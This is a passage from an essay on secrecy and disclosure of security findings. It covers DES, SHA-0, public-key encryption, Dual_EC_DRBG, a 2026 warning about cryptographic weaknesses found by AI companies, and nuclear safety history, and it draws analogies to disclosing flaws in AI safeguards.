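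Banks and other users of DES were protected against differential cryptanalysis for about 13 years before the public knew that the attack existed, but designers of other ciphers had no such protection. In 1987, engineers at the Japanese telephone company NTT published FEAL, a cipher intended to run faster than DES in software. They could copy the tables of DES but could not learn from them which attack a new design had to resist. Biham and Shamir showed that differential cryptanalysis could break the original four-round FEAL with eight chosen messages. Even with 31 rounds, the attack was faster than trying every key. Secrecy was not the only reason FEAL was weak, since the Dutch cryptographer Bert den Boer had already broken the four-round version by other means in 1988. Still, an engineer who knew IBM's design rules would have been very unlikely to propose that version.

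Publication also advanced the field. In 1993, three years after Biham and Shamir's first paper, Mitsuru Matsui of Mitsubishi Electric published linear cryptanalysis, which breaks DES with about 2⁴³ messages that the attacker only has to know, not choose. IBM's tables resisted this attack much less than they resisted Biham and Shamir's. It is still unclear whether the NSA had missed the attack or had known about it and accepted the risk, and either possibility should worry anyone who relies on a secret evaluation. Designers of later ciphers, including the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) that replaced DES, published arguments for why neither attack would work against their designs.

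In the AI example, a government laboratory could likewise tell one developer what to change in the failed filter but keep the reason secret. That developer's customers would be safer, but other developers could go on building filters with the same fault, much as NTT did with its cipher.

### A correction to a hash function

The NSA was a little more open about its next well-known correction. A hash function reduces a message of any length to a short fingerprint, and digital signature systems sign the fingerprint instead of the whole message. Two messages with the same fingerprint are called a collision. Anyone who can construct a collision can get a signature on a harmless contract and attach it to a fraudulent contract. In 1993 NIST published the Secure Hash Algorithm, an NSA design with a 160-bit fingerprint. In 1995 NIST replaced it because the NSA had found a flaw that made it less secure,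 but the NSA did not describe the flaw. Cryptographers now call the two versions SHA-0 and SHA-1.

Public researchers could still compare SHA-0 with SHA-1, which differ by only one operation. Both functions expand a message block of sixteen 32-bit words into 80 words by combining earlier words. In SHA-0, each bit of a new word depends only on the bits in the same position in earlier words. SHA-1 also rotates each new word by one place, which mixes the bit positions.

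In 1998, the French cryptographers Florent Chabaud and Antoine Joux explained why SHA-0 needed correcting. An attacker can change one bit position and cancel the effects with further changes in the following steps. All these changes can be made to fit together because SHA-0 does not mix bit positions when it expands the message. Chabaud and Joux estimated that finding a collision this way would take about 2⁶¹ operations, compared with about 2⁸⁰ for the generic method, which is some 500,000 times as many. Their method did not beat the generic one on SHA-1, the corrected version, and they took this as strong evidence that the correction had worked. Joux and colleagues found a SHA-0 collision in 2004.

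The public benefited from a terse warning in this case. Anyone who switched in 1995 was safe from a practical attack that arrived nine years later. The correction also showed researchers where to look for the flaw. Attackers can compare the two versions too, which is an inherent difficulty in publishing a repair without explaining it.

But the public could not tell how much the repair had achieved. In 2005 Xiaoyun Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu published an attack on SHA-1 itself, and in 2017 researchers from the Dutch institute CWI and Google produced a collision. If the NSA had published its analysis in 1995, academics could have started testing the repair's limits three years earlier, when there was relatively little software to replace.

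### Public-key encryption at GCHQ

Unlike the agencies in the DES and SHA-0 cases, which withheld an attack, GCHQ withheld a method of protection. Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange encrypted messages first had to share a secret key, usually by courier. James Ellis, a GCHQ engineer, argued in an internal paper in January 1970 that this was unnecessary in principle, because a sender could protect a message without knowing any secret if the recipient took part in the encryption. Ellis proved that such a system could exist but had no practical way to build one.

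Clifford Cocks, a mathematician who had recently joined GCHQ, found a method of public-key encryption in November 1973. The recipient picks two large prime numbers, multiplies them and makes the product public. Anyone can use the product to encrypt a message, but decrypting it requires the original primes, and nobody knew a fast way to recover those from the product. In January 1974, Malcolm Williamson, another GCHQ mathematician, found a way for two people to agree on a secret key over a line that others are listening to.

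GCHQ shared the work with the NSA but made little use of it, partly because the computers of the time were too slow. Diffie and Hellman published the idea of public-key encryption in 1976, together with a key agreement method much like Williamson's. Ronald Rivest, Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed in 1977 with RSA, which closely resembled Cocks's scheme. GCHQ did not confirm that its researchers had been first until December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died.

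Secrecy delayed the public by at most six years for the general idea of public-key cryptography and four for a practical scheme. GCHQ arguably lost more. Diffie and Hellman realised that public keys could also work in reverse, so that the owner of a private key could sign a document and anyone could check the signature. Signatures are now essential to software updates and secure websites, but the GCHQ papers from the early 1970s do not develop them. The handful of people at GCHQ had one application in mind and overlooked a use that a larger group with commercial problems to solve soon found.

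GCHQ had a motive to keep public-key encryption secret even though the technology is defensive. A signals intelligence agency reads other people's messages, so it gains nothing when they learn to protect them better. An agency could have a similar motive to withhold a method of making AI models more reliable if it thought that rivals' less reliable models gave its own side an advantage. GCHQ's admission in 1997 was of no technical use because the public already knew everything in the papers. It could only correct the history and give three people credit for their work.

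### Dual_EC_DRBG and the loss of trust

Coppersmith's account of DES might have encouraged people to accept unexplained advice from the NSA, since the tables had turned out to be stronger than critics feared. Dual_EC_DRBG undid much of this goodwill. It is a random number generator, which produces the unpredictable numbers that software uses to make keys. The NSA wrote it, and NIST included it in a 2006 standard alongside alternatives that were hundreds of times faster.

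The generator uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a type of equation cryptographers use because certain calculations on it are easy to do but hard to reverse. At each step, the generator multiplies Q by a secret number and releases most of the result as random output. It then multiplies P by the same number to get the next secret number. The standard gave values for P and Q without explaining where they came from.

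In August 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed out that whoever chose the points could have picked Q and a private number d, and set P equal to d times Q. That person could take a single output, try the roughly 65,000 possibilities for the missing part and multiply the result by d. This would give the generator's next secret number, and with it all future output, including any keys. Shumow and Ferguson did not accuse the NSA of having done this, and nobody could prove that a back door existed without knowing d.

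NIST kept the generator in the standard and allowed users to generate their own points. In September 2013 the *New York Times*, drawing on documents from the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, reported that the NSA had planted a weakness in the 2006 standard. NIST then advised against using the generator and later removed it. In December Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make the generator the default in a widely used software library. RSA denied knowingly adopting a flawed product.

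The NSA has never confirmed the back door. Michael Wertheimer, its former research director, came closest in 2015, when he wrote in the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society* that the agency's failure to drop support for the algorithm after 2007 was regrettable. The algorithm also exposed users to other attackers. In December 2015, the network equipment maker Juniper announced that someone had inserted unauthorised code in its firewalls. Outside researchers found that the intruders had replaced Juniper's value of Q, presumably with one whose secret they knew.

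Advisers told NIST in 2014 that it could keep consulting the NSA but must have enough expertise of its own to reject the agency's advice. Other countries were warier. In 2018 an international standards committee turned down two NSA ciphers for small devices, Simon and Speck, after delegates complained that the agency did not explain its design choices well enough. Nobody had published a practical attack on the full version of either cipher. If they were as good as the NSA claimed, the public lost two useful ciphers because the agency had apparently weakened a random number generator.

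### How long the secrets lasted

| Secret | Insiders knew by | Outsiders published | Insiders confirmed | Years to publication | Years to confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 | 1990 | 1994 | 16 | 20 |
| Weakness in SHA-0 | 1995 | 1998 | Flaw in 1995, details never | 3 | None for the details |
| Idea of public-key encryption | 1970 | 1976 | 1997 | 6 | 27 |
| Encryption with a product of primes | 1973 | 1977 | 1997 | 4 | 24 |
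| Suspected back door in Dual_EC_DRBG | 2006 | 2007, as a possibility | Never | 1 | None |

The dates in the second column are the latest possible. For example, the NSA may have known about differential cryptanalysis before IBM did. The table also leaves out secrets that outsiders have not yet found and nobody has admitted, so the typical delay is probably longer than these cases suggest. Official confirmation came too late to help researchers except in the case of SHA-0, where the NSA at least confirmed that the flaw existed.

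### The warning of December 2026

On 2 December 2026 the NSA gave another warning with little explanation, this time about discoveries made by private companies. In a joint statement with CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director, it announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. The agencies had consulted the companies and saw no "immediate and widespread threat". They did not name the companies or the affected algorithms.

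The same day, the NSA issued its own press release urging operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography. These newer algorithms are designed to withstand quantum computers, which could one day break much of today's encryption. The NSA described a "significant threat", which Reuters could not immediately reconcile with the joint statement, according to The Korea Herald's *US agency says recent discoveries by AI firms pose 'significant threat'* (2026). On a close reading, the two are compatible, because the NSA's release was describing the discoveries and quantum computing together and did not call the combined threat immediate.

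*Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the NSA, in its technical guidance, told operators to find and remove several methods that the government has not approved, including some that protect websites, sign software and secure cryptocurrencies. The agency did not say that anyone had broken them. For systems that could not yet move to the new standards, it suggested larger versions of older algorithms, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys.

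Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, had heard about the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists on 3 December that the discovery was new, valid and separate from Anthropic's published work on lattices, the mathematics behind some of the post-quantum standards. In *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, Martin (2026) reports that Whitehouse would not identify the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers. He referred journalists to the NSA when they asked who had made the discovery and why the details were secret.

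On 5 December, two of the companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, disclosed in a joint statement that researchers at each had separately found weaknesses "in the underlying mathematics" of some internet cryptography while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The companies had reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

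VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the companies and the administration had been discussing the matter privately since the summer, before the warning. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI about unexpectedly fast progress on the relevant mathematics. The administration asked them to pause the work, partly because it feared that China might steal it, and it is unclear whether all of them did. VandeHei did not name his sources. If he is right, CAISI, whose mandate is to lead unclassified evaluations, knew about the capability for months without mentioning it publicly.

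The legal position also differs from the DES case, because the classification order and its review procedures ordinarily don't cover the companies' own research. The NSA may have classified its own analysis, and the channel through which the NCSC learned of the discovery suggests it did. But the companies presented their silence as a choice made in consultation with officials.

### What outsiders could work out

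Eamonn Postlethwaite, a lecturer in cryptography at King's College London, gave three possible explanations in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to breaking news from tech companies* on 3 December. The first was a new attack on one of the mathematical problems that protect today's encryption, such as the one behind RSA. He thought this would be "fairly serious" if the attack was efficient and ran on ordinary computers. The second was a better quantum algorithm for the same problems, which would let a smaller or less reliable quantum computer solve them. The third was an improvement in quantum error correction, which keeps a quantum computer's calculations accurate. This would also let an attacker use a smaller machine.

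In Postlethwaite's view, no public evidence favoured any of the three, and all of them would justify moving to post-quantum cryptography. He did infer from the tone of the official statements that people with full information still considered the new algorithms sound. Vladi Sassone of the University of Southampton went further in the same collection. His understanding was that AI had found theoretical weaknesses with no practical use at present, partly because of cost, but he gave no source for this.

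The companies' statement two days later made better error correction an unlikely explanation. Error correction improves the machine that carries out an attack, but Anthropic and OpenAI said the weaknesses were in the mathematics of the encryption and "have always existed". The remaining explanations are a new attack for ordinary computers or a better quantum algorithm. VandeHei wrote that the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. That sounds more like an attack on ordinary computers, though it is weak evidence for such an important distinction.

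Other outsiders tried to infer the answer from what the NSA still allowed. Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, noticed that the NSA still accepted a 2015 list of older algorithms as a temporary measure. He concluded that the weakness affected smaller, 256-bit elliptic curves, which the list omits, and suspected that the NSA had known about it for more than a decade. Researchers had used this method successfully on SHA-0, by comparing it with its approved replacement, SHA-1. The inference is weaker here because the 2015 list differs from common practice in many ways, while SHA-0 and SHA-1 differed in only one operation. The NSA might also have pointed to the list because it was the existing fallback. Wang's suspicion about 2015 remains speculation, although Dual_EC_DRBG makes it understandable.

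Inferring from silence had not worked well in November either. A week before the companies came forward, *Cryptography in the Age of AI* (Cook, 2026) gave a reason to doubt rumours that AI laboratories were holding back dangerous results on encryption. By then the companies had probably been talking to the government for months.

How informed organisations treat their own systems may be a better clue. Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward their own move to post-quantum cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems to finish earlier. The NCSC also called for urgent action but kept its existing deadline of the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems. The companies may know more than the NCSC, or they may just have fewer old machines to replace. An outsider can conclude only that neither the companies nor the NCSC expect a collapse within weeks.

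### What an unexplained warning can achieve

The NSA's warning about the quantum threat to encryption gave organisations a reason to act, even though they could not check it. People pay attention to such warnings because the agency seldom issues them. Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* quoted Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptography researcher at Florida Atlantic University, calling such a warning "quite rare". Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, endorsed the advice the same day, according to ABC News' *'Do not ignore this'* (2026).

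The advice was also relatively safe to follow. NIST selected the main post-quantum algorithms through an open international competition that began in 2016, and cryptographers have spent years trying to break them. An operator who distrusts the NSA because of Dual_EC_DRBG can still read that research. Most organisations would have had to make the change anyway, since a June 2026 executive order had already set federal deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems. If the warning turns out to be exaggerated, they will have spent the money a few years early.

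However, an operator with thousands of systems cannot replace them all at once and needs to know which to replace first. If the weakness affects digital signatures, software updates may be the priority. If it affects key exchange, the priority is data that must stay confidential for years, because adversaries are already collecting encrypted traffic in the hope of reading it later. No new algorithm can protect messages they have already copied, and the senders cannot judge what they may have exposed without knowing which encryption is weak.

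The lack of detail also encouraged rumours. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (Johnson, 2026) described increasingly dire speculation in the absence of information, including fears that banks and large parts of the internet were days or weeks from being vulnerable. The companies' statement addressed some of this at almost no risk. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) noted that the *Financial Times* had already reported on 3 December that the companies' models were behind the warning. The agencies could probably have said on 2 December that the post-quantum standards were unaffected and that the discoveries were unrelated to Anthropic's lattice papers.

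Researchers are worst off, because many newer systems, such as protocols that prove a statement without revealing the data behind it, depend on mathematics related to the encryption now in use. Their designers cannot find out whether these systems share the weakness, much like the engineers who designed FEAL. In July, Anthropic had instead published two attacks that its researchers found with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explained that one attack significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and the other worked on a shortened version of AES. Neither affected any system in production, so other cryptographers could study the methods without endangering users.

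There is a case for waiting to publish an attack on encryption that billions of people use, at least until most of them have moved to something else. But such an attack seems unlikely to stay secret as long as differential cryptanalysis, which no one outside IBM and the agencies published for sixteen years. Anthropic and OpenAI, working separately, reached similar results within months and expect others to follow, though they did not say whether they had found the same weaknesses.

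A government that finds a fault in an AI safeguard will usually have less to offer than the NSA did in December, because developers have no openly tested standard filter to switch to. If officials said only that a certain kind of filter was unsafe, developers could withdraw their models or look for the fault themselves, but they would need at least some of the explanation to find it.

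## How did nuclear safety knowledge leave secret programmes?

American nuclear weapon designs are Restricted Data, but a good deal of knowledge about preventing nuclear accidents is public. American officials published the accident standards that their bombs had to meet, told the Soviet Union about a lock that prevents unauthorised use, and released much of what they knew about reactors. They usually disclosed the principle but kept the design secret. Soviet engineers were much worse at sharing what they knew about a flaw they found in a type of civilian power reactor in 1983. They never properly explained it to the reactors' operators, and one of the reactors exploded in 1986.

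### Public safety targets for secret bombs

A typical nuclear bomb has a plutonium core surrounded by ordinary high explosive. To set off a nuclear explosion, the explosive has to squeeze the core evenly, which takes carefully timed detonation at more than one point. A fire or a crash would probably set off the explosive at a single point and squeeze the core unevenly. A bomb is one-point safe if detonation at a single point almost never produces a significant nuclear explosion.

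In 1968 Carl Walske, who chaired the Pentagon's liaison committee with the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), set numerical limits for this kind of accident and others. The AEC was the civilian agency that made the bombs. The House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990) printed the limits word for word. In summary, they are:

| Situation | What must not happen | Highest permitted probability |
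|---|---|---|
| The explosive goes off at any one point | A nuclear yield above four pounds of TNT | 1 in 1 million |
| Normal storage and operation, before the arming signal | Premature nuclear detonation | 1 in 1 billion per warhead lifetime |
| Fire, crash or other abnormal conditions, before the arming signal | Premature nuclear detonation | 1 in 1 million per accident or exposure |

Walske also required one-point safety to be inherent in the nuclear design, so designers could not achieve it by adding a separate safety device. The limits do not cover the ordinary explosive, which could still destroy the bomb and scatter plutonium over a wide area. In 1990 there was no numerical standard for such an accident.

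How strict a probability limit is depends heavily on the period and the number of weapons it covers. The United States had about 30,000 nuclear weapons in 1968. If every weapon just met the limit of one in a billion per lifetime, the chance that any of them would ever go off in normal conditions was about 3 in 100,000. A limit of one in a million per weapon per year would have allowed a 3% chance of an accidental nuclear explosion somewhere in the stockpile every year, though it sounds almost as strict. Anyone can do this arithmetic without knowing how a bomb works, which makes such targets useful to publish.

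Testing the third limit directly would take about a million accidents, so engineers calculate it by multiplying probabilities. In 1972 Sandia National Laboratory developed a system called Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety, which seals the parts needed for detonation behind a barrier. Electrical power can enter only through two switches, called strong links. One closes when an operator enters coded information and the other when the weapon senses the motion of its intended flight. Analyses and tests gave confidence that fewer than one in a thousand accidents would get past a given strong link. If the two links are independent, fewer than one in a million would get past both. The system also includes a weak link, a part required for detonation that is designed to fail in a fire before the strong links do.

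The calculation is valid only if the switches close independently. If the same fire could close both, multiplying their probabilities would greatly understate the risk. The committee's experts acknowledged that nobody could physically confirm such tiny probabilities for every possible accident. They recommended looking for the largest remaining dangers and changing the design to remove them.

The published targets also let the public see when the government missed them, and the figures involved would not have helped anyone build a bomb. At the start of 1990, more than two decades after Walske's letters, only slightly more than half of American weapons had the Sandia system, and only a quarter had the newer explosive that is much less likely to go off in a crash.

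### The Goldsboro memo

On 24 January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs, each more than a hundred times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Neither produced a nuclear explosion. Newspapers reported the crash at once, and in 1962 the physicist Ralph Lapp wrote that five of six safety devices on one bomb had failed.

In 1969 Parker Jones, a safety supervisor at Sandia, reviewed Lapp's account in a secret memo. Jones corrected the number of safety devices to four but shared Lapp's alarm. One device gave no protection in the air, and the break-up of the aircraft had defeated two more. Only a simple low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe, and Jones thought an electrical short during the break-up could credibly have bypassed it. The memo became public in September 2013, when the *Guardian* published a copy that the journalist Eric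 Schlosser had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act.

The 44-year delay probably did little to slow repairs, because Sandia's engineers already knew about the problem. Their strong links respond only to a signal that stray current is very unlikely to reproduce. The delay harmed the public more. American bombers flew continuous patrols with nuclear weapons in the 1960s, and Jones concluded that this type of bomb had not been safe enough for these patrols. People living under the flight paths had no official assessment of the risk. The patrols had ended and the bomb had left service by the time Jones wrote the memo, so it is hard to see what military purpose the next four decades of secrecy served.

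### The Drell panel

A 1990 dispute over another weapon shows how experts with clearances can bring safety knowledge into public debate. The SRAM-A was a short-range missile carried by bombers kept loaded on alert near runways. Its warhead lacked the Sandia system. Since 1974 specialists had warned repeatedly that a fire on board, perhaps during an engine-start drill, could scatter plutonium or even cause a nuclear explosion. The missiles were still on the bombers in the spring of 1990, when the weapon laboratories' concerns reached the press. In June Defense Secretary Dick Cheney took them off alert.

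The House Armed Services Committee asked three physicists to review the safety of the whole stockpile. Sidney Drell of Stanford University chaired the panel, joined by John Foster, a former director of the Livermore weapon laboratory, and the Nobel laureate Charles Townes. They examined classified designs and reported in December. A separate section assessing individual weapons and an appendix were classified as Secret and Restricted Data. The rest was unclassified, and an academic journal published an extract as *Nuclear Warhead Safety* (Drell, Foster and Townes, 1990).

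The unclassified text was unusually specific for a document written for the public. It revealed that new three-dimensional computer simulations had shown that the risk of accidental nuclear detonation was higher for some warheads than experts had believed. It also questioned the design of the W88, a new warhead for the Navy's Trident II missile. The W88 used the more sensitive type of explosive and sat close to a rocket motor whose fuel could detonate. The panel worried that dropping a missile while loading it onto a submarine might set off the fuel and then the warheads.

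Readers also learned the trade-offs of a safer design, so a member of Congress could weigh the options without seeing a blueprint. With the less sensitive explosive, the missile could have carried seven warheads instead of eight, with the same range and the same yield per warhead. It could also have carried all eight with about 10% less range or a lower yield per warhead. The panel pointed out that attaching the warheads after the missile was inside the submarine would also remove the loading risk.

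Cheney removed the SRAM-A from alert six months before the panel's report appeared, so the panel's influence on the stockpile is easy to overstate. The panel noted that the removal followed public disclosure. Classified warnings over 16 years had failed to get the missile taken off alert. The people who received those warnings had the clearances and the technical details, so secrecy alone cannot explain the delay. A 1985 presidential task group complained that the government had identified ways to improve safety in 1973 but did not start modifying weapons until 1984. Military performance had taken priority over safety, and publicity changed that for the SRAM-A within weeks.

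After the report, the Defense and Energy departments set up a joint safety committee like the one the panel had proposed. The panel had also discussed nuclear artillery shells. President George H. W. Bush ordered their elimination in September 1991, but mainly because the Cold War was ending. The Navy kept the W88, and when the government refurbished the warhead three decades later, it again used the more sensitive explosive.

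Supporters of nuclear testing also cited the published findings, arguing that the newly discovered problems showed why the country needed tests. Congress asked Ray Kidder, a Livermore physicist, for a second opinion. In the unclassified version of his report, which the Federation of American Scientists has put online, Kidder estimated that bringing the remaining weapons up to modern safety standards would take 10 to 20 tests. In 1992 Congress allowed up to 15 more tests, mainly for safety, after which testing had to stop. The government conducted none of them. Legislators could bargain over the number of tests even though they could not publicly discuss what each test would do.

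Some critics thought the campaign for safer weapons was misguided. *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, published by the Los Alamos Study Group, a disarmament group in New Mexico, estimated that a nuclear weapon accident was roughly a million times less likely to kill someone than other accidents were. The group argued that the campaign was really meant to protect jobs and funding. The historical record gives the first claim some support but cannot settle it, because one accidental nuclear explosion would completely change the average. The accusation about motives is a useful caution for AI too, because an agency that alone can see a danger may also ask for money to deal with it.

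### Permissive action links

A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock built into a nuclear weapon that keeps it from arming until someone enters a code held by a higher authority. Later versions also disable the weapon after several wrong codes. President Kennedy's government wanted the locks mainly for American weapons stationed with allies in Europe. According to the National Security Archive, officials worried that an ally might seize a weapon or that a mentally disturbed person might try to fire one. Kennedy's secret White House order of June 1962, *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), required the locks on all weapons assigned to NATO.

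Six months later John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, discussed American measures against accidental and unauthorised use, including these locks, in a public speech at the University of Michigan. The Cuban missile crisis had ended weeks before. Historians generally think he was signalling to Moscow, because an unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed millions of Americans. He explained what the locks were for but not how they worked.

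RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) goes further, describing the American approach as sharing the technology itself with the Soviet Union. The speech conveyed only the idea, which was useful without the hardware because Soviet engineers could build their own switches. They would have been unlikely to trust American switches inside Soviet warheads.

The United States gave France more detailed help from the 1970s. The political scientist Richard Ullman revealed in 1989 that American officials had used "negative guidance", in which French scientists described their plans and the Americans indicated whether those plans were on the right track. This let the Americans steer the work without handing over their designs, although enough yes-or-no answers can reveal a great deal. The help also went well beyond safety, to the design of warheads and missiles.

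Pakistan received much less. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States spent about $100 million on a classified programme to help secure Pakistan's nuclear arsenal. That was roughly 1% of American aid to the country over the period, according to *Managing the Danger from Pakistan's Nuclear Stockpile*. The money paid for training and equipment, including helicopters, night-vision goggles and nuclear detectors. American officials also debated offering permissive action links (PALs) but decided against it.

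The United States gave legal reasons for the refusal, Dawn reported. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Pakistan does not count as a nuclear-weapon state, so the United States may not help it make or acquire nuclear weapons. The refusal was also strategic, according to RAND, because American policymakers feared Pakistan would keep its weapons at higher readiness if it had better control over them. Pakistani officials suspected that American parts might contain a hidden way to disable the warheads. Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos who had promoted the locks in the 1960s, told the *New York Times* that any country with nuclear weapons should get help with such locks.

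Agnew's argument is strong for the basic idea of a lock, which Pakistan already knew about, but weaker for the hardware. A lock that thieves cannot bypass has to be built deep into the weapon, so explaining how to install one could mean discussing the warhead's design. The United States could and did give Pakistan fences and detectors without that problem, but even this aid was sensitive. The *Times* had known about the programme for more than three years before it published the story in 2007, and had waited at the government's request (Columbia Journalism Review, 2007).

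### Geneva 1955 and the SL-1 accident

Governments released far more about reactors than about bombs. In August 1955 the United Nations held a conference in Geneva on the peaceful uses of atomic energy, with delegates from 73 countries and more than a thousand papers. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France published measurements of how readily materials absorb neutrons or split, which every reactor designer needs. American and Soviet scientists found that their separate secret measurements closely agreed. Their governments still withheld bomb designs and most details of uranium enrichment and submarine reactors.

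The exchange included safety research. American scientists described experiments with BORAX, a small reactor in Idaho cooled by boiling water. When the power rose suddenly, steam bubbles formed and slowed the chain reaction, so the reactor shut itself down. Control rods absorb neutrons, and operators withdraw them to start or speed up the chain reaction. In the last experiment, the scientists deliberately destroyed the reactor by pulling a control rod out very quickly.

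The openness also spread knowledge that was useful for weapons. In the 1950s, governments released chemical methods for extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel. India used one of these methods, called Purex, at the plant that supplied plutonium for its first nuclear test in 1974. The governments had intended the methods for electricity generation, but the same chemistry works for bombs. The BORAX results carried no comparable risk, because knowing how a reactor shuts itself down doesn't help anyone collect plutonium.

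On 3 January 1961, three weeks before the Goldsboro crash, an accident at SL-1, an Army reactor in Idaho, killed three servicemen. The reactor was a prototype for powering remote military bases. During maintenance, one of the men lifted the central control rod about 50 centimetres, when the job required about 10. Within a few thousandths of a second, the power rose to thousands of times the normal level, causing a steam explosion that threw the reactor vessel into the air.

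Congress held public hearings that June, and the AEC published the findings of its investigators and of the engineers who took the wreck apart. The reports covered the sequence of events, earlier problems with sticking rods and the weakness of a design in which moving a single rod could start a runaway reaction. No one found out why the man had lifted the rod so far. Other reactor designers didn't need to know, because they could make sure that no single rod could start such a reaction. Engineers usually cite SL-1 as the origin of the rule that a reactor must stay shut down even when its most effective rod is fully withdrawn.

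The lesson of an accident at a military reactor is easier to publish when the reactor resembles civilian ones, as SL-1 did. But people may not apply a lesson even after it is published. The BORAX scientists had already shown in 1954 what suddenly withdrawing a control rod could do to a small boiling-water reactor, and their laboratory later designed SL-1.

### What Soviet engineers knew before Chernobyl

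The Soviet Union adopted a similar rule. Its 1974 safety regulations required at least one system to be able to shut a reactor down even if one of the most effective control mechanisms failed. The RBMK, the reactor type at Chernobyl in Ukraine, did not comply. A Soviet commission led by Nikolai Shteynberg documented this in a 1991 report. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reprinted the report in *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), along with a reassessment by its own safety advisers.

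The most dangerous flaw was in the control rods. Most rods had a length of graphite hanging below the absorbing part, which made them more effective because graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water. When an operator withdrew a rod completely, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water below it. When the rod moved down again, the graphite first pushed out that water, which had been absorbing neutrons. An emergency shutdown could therefore briefly speed up the chain reaction in the lower part of the core before slowing it, an effect engineers call a positive scram.

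The effect was worst when operators had withdrawn almost all the rods. They tracked this with the operating reactivity margin, roughly the number of rods' worth of absorption still in the core. Later calculations showed that with a margin of seven, pressing the emergency button would have increased the reaction for the first eight seconds. Steam made matters worse because in the RBMK, unlike in BORAX, extra steam could speed up the reaction.

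Engineers discovered the positive scram in November and December 1983 while starting up two new reactors, Ignalina 1 in Lithuania and Chernobyl 4, which exploded in April 1986. The specialists who supervised the start-ups proposed redesigning the control rods and limiting how many operators could withdraw completely. The Kurchatov Institute, the scientific supervisor for the reactor design, recognised the effect as extremely dangerous and predicted that further analysis would probably reveal other hazardous situations.

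The chief designer did inform the other RBMK plants, in a letter that announced restrictions on withdrawing rods and promised design changes. Neither followed, and the IAEA's advisers concluded that people had apparently forgotten the matter. Even the proposed restriction was inadequate, because it would have let operators fully withdraw 150 of the reactor's 211 rods and run with a margin of only three to five, when the existing rules required at least 15.

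The operators had that rule but did not know the reason for it. Officials introduced it after a 1975 accident at Leningrad damaged the fuel in a similar reactor. A government commission concluded in 1976 that RBMKs needed a faster emergency shutdown system. But the official explanation for the accident was a manufacturing defect, and nobody told operators elsewhere about the design problems. According to an account from the operators' side in Nuclear Engineering International, they thought the minimum margin was there to help them spread power evenly through the core. Their documents did not mention that at low margins the emergency system could raise the reactor's power instead of reducing it.

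On the night of the accident, the operators were testing whether a slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps. The margin fell well below 15. The operators probably didn't know the exact value, because the instruments that calculated it were 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes for each reading. The IAEA's advisers still blamed them for changing the test procedure on the spot. But someone who believes a limit is about efficiency will break it more readily than someone who knows the reactor may fail to shut down.

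### Why the warning did not travel

Formal secrecy was only part of the reason. The Ministry of Medium Machine Building designed the RBMK and ran the Soviet nuclear weapons programme, while a different ministry operated Chernobyl. Until 1984 the state committee responsible for nuclear safety was part of the design ministry it supervised. The IAEA's advisers blamed poor communication between designers and operators, weak regulation and the widespread belief that the conditions for a positive scram would never arise. Their report does not show that anyone classified the 1983 finding to keep it from the plants.

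Officials concealed the rod flaw more deliberately after the accident. When Soviet scientists presented their account to experts in Vienna in August 1986, they left out the flaw and blamed an improbable series of operator errors. By then the government had known about the flaw for more than two years and had approved repairs less than seven weeks after the explosion. The IAEA's advisers accepted the Soviet account. Western analysts then found that it did not fully explain such a violent power surge, looked for an additional cause and publicly suggested the positive scram. Soviet experts acknowledged it in 1987, but the IAEA's advisers did not revise their conclusions until 1992.

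This suggests that outside experts could have found the flaw much earlier if they had had the drawings. The advisers likewise wrote that an independent technical review would surely have revealed the design's weaknesses. Shteynberg told Nuclear Engineering International that the design bureau and the Kurchatov Institute refused to give even his official commission data from the reactor's control instruments.

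A fuller warning would have done the Soviet Union little harm. It could have told operators to keep a certain number of control rods partly inserted because the emergency system might otherwise accelerate the reaction. This would not have helped anyone build a bomb, though it would have embarrassed the designers and might have forced plants to produce less electricity until engineers had replaced the rods.

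### Do AI safety findings have the same features?

Nuclear officials shared safety knowledge most readily when both sides wanted to prevent the same accident and when they could separate a safety principle from the weapon's design. For example, they could explain the principle of a coded lock without disclosing how to fit one inside a warhead, which had to stay secret.

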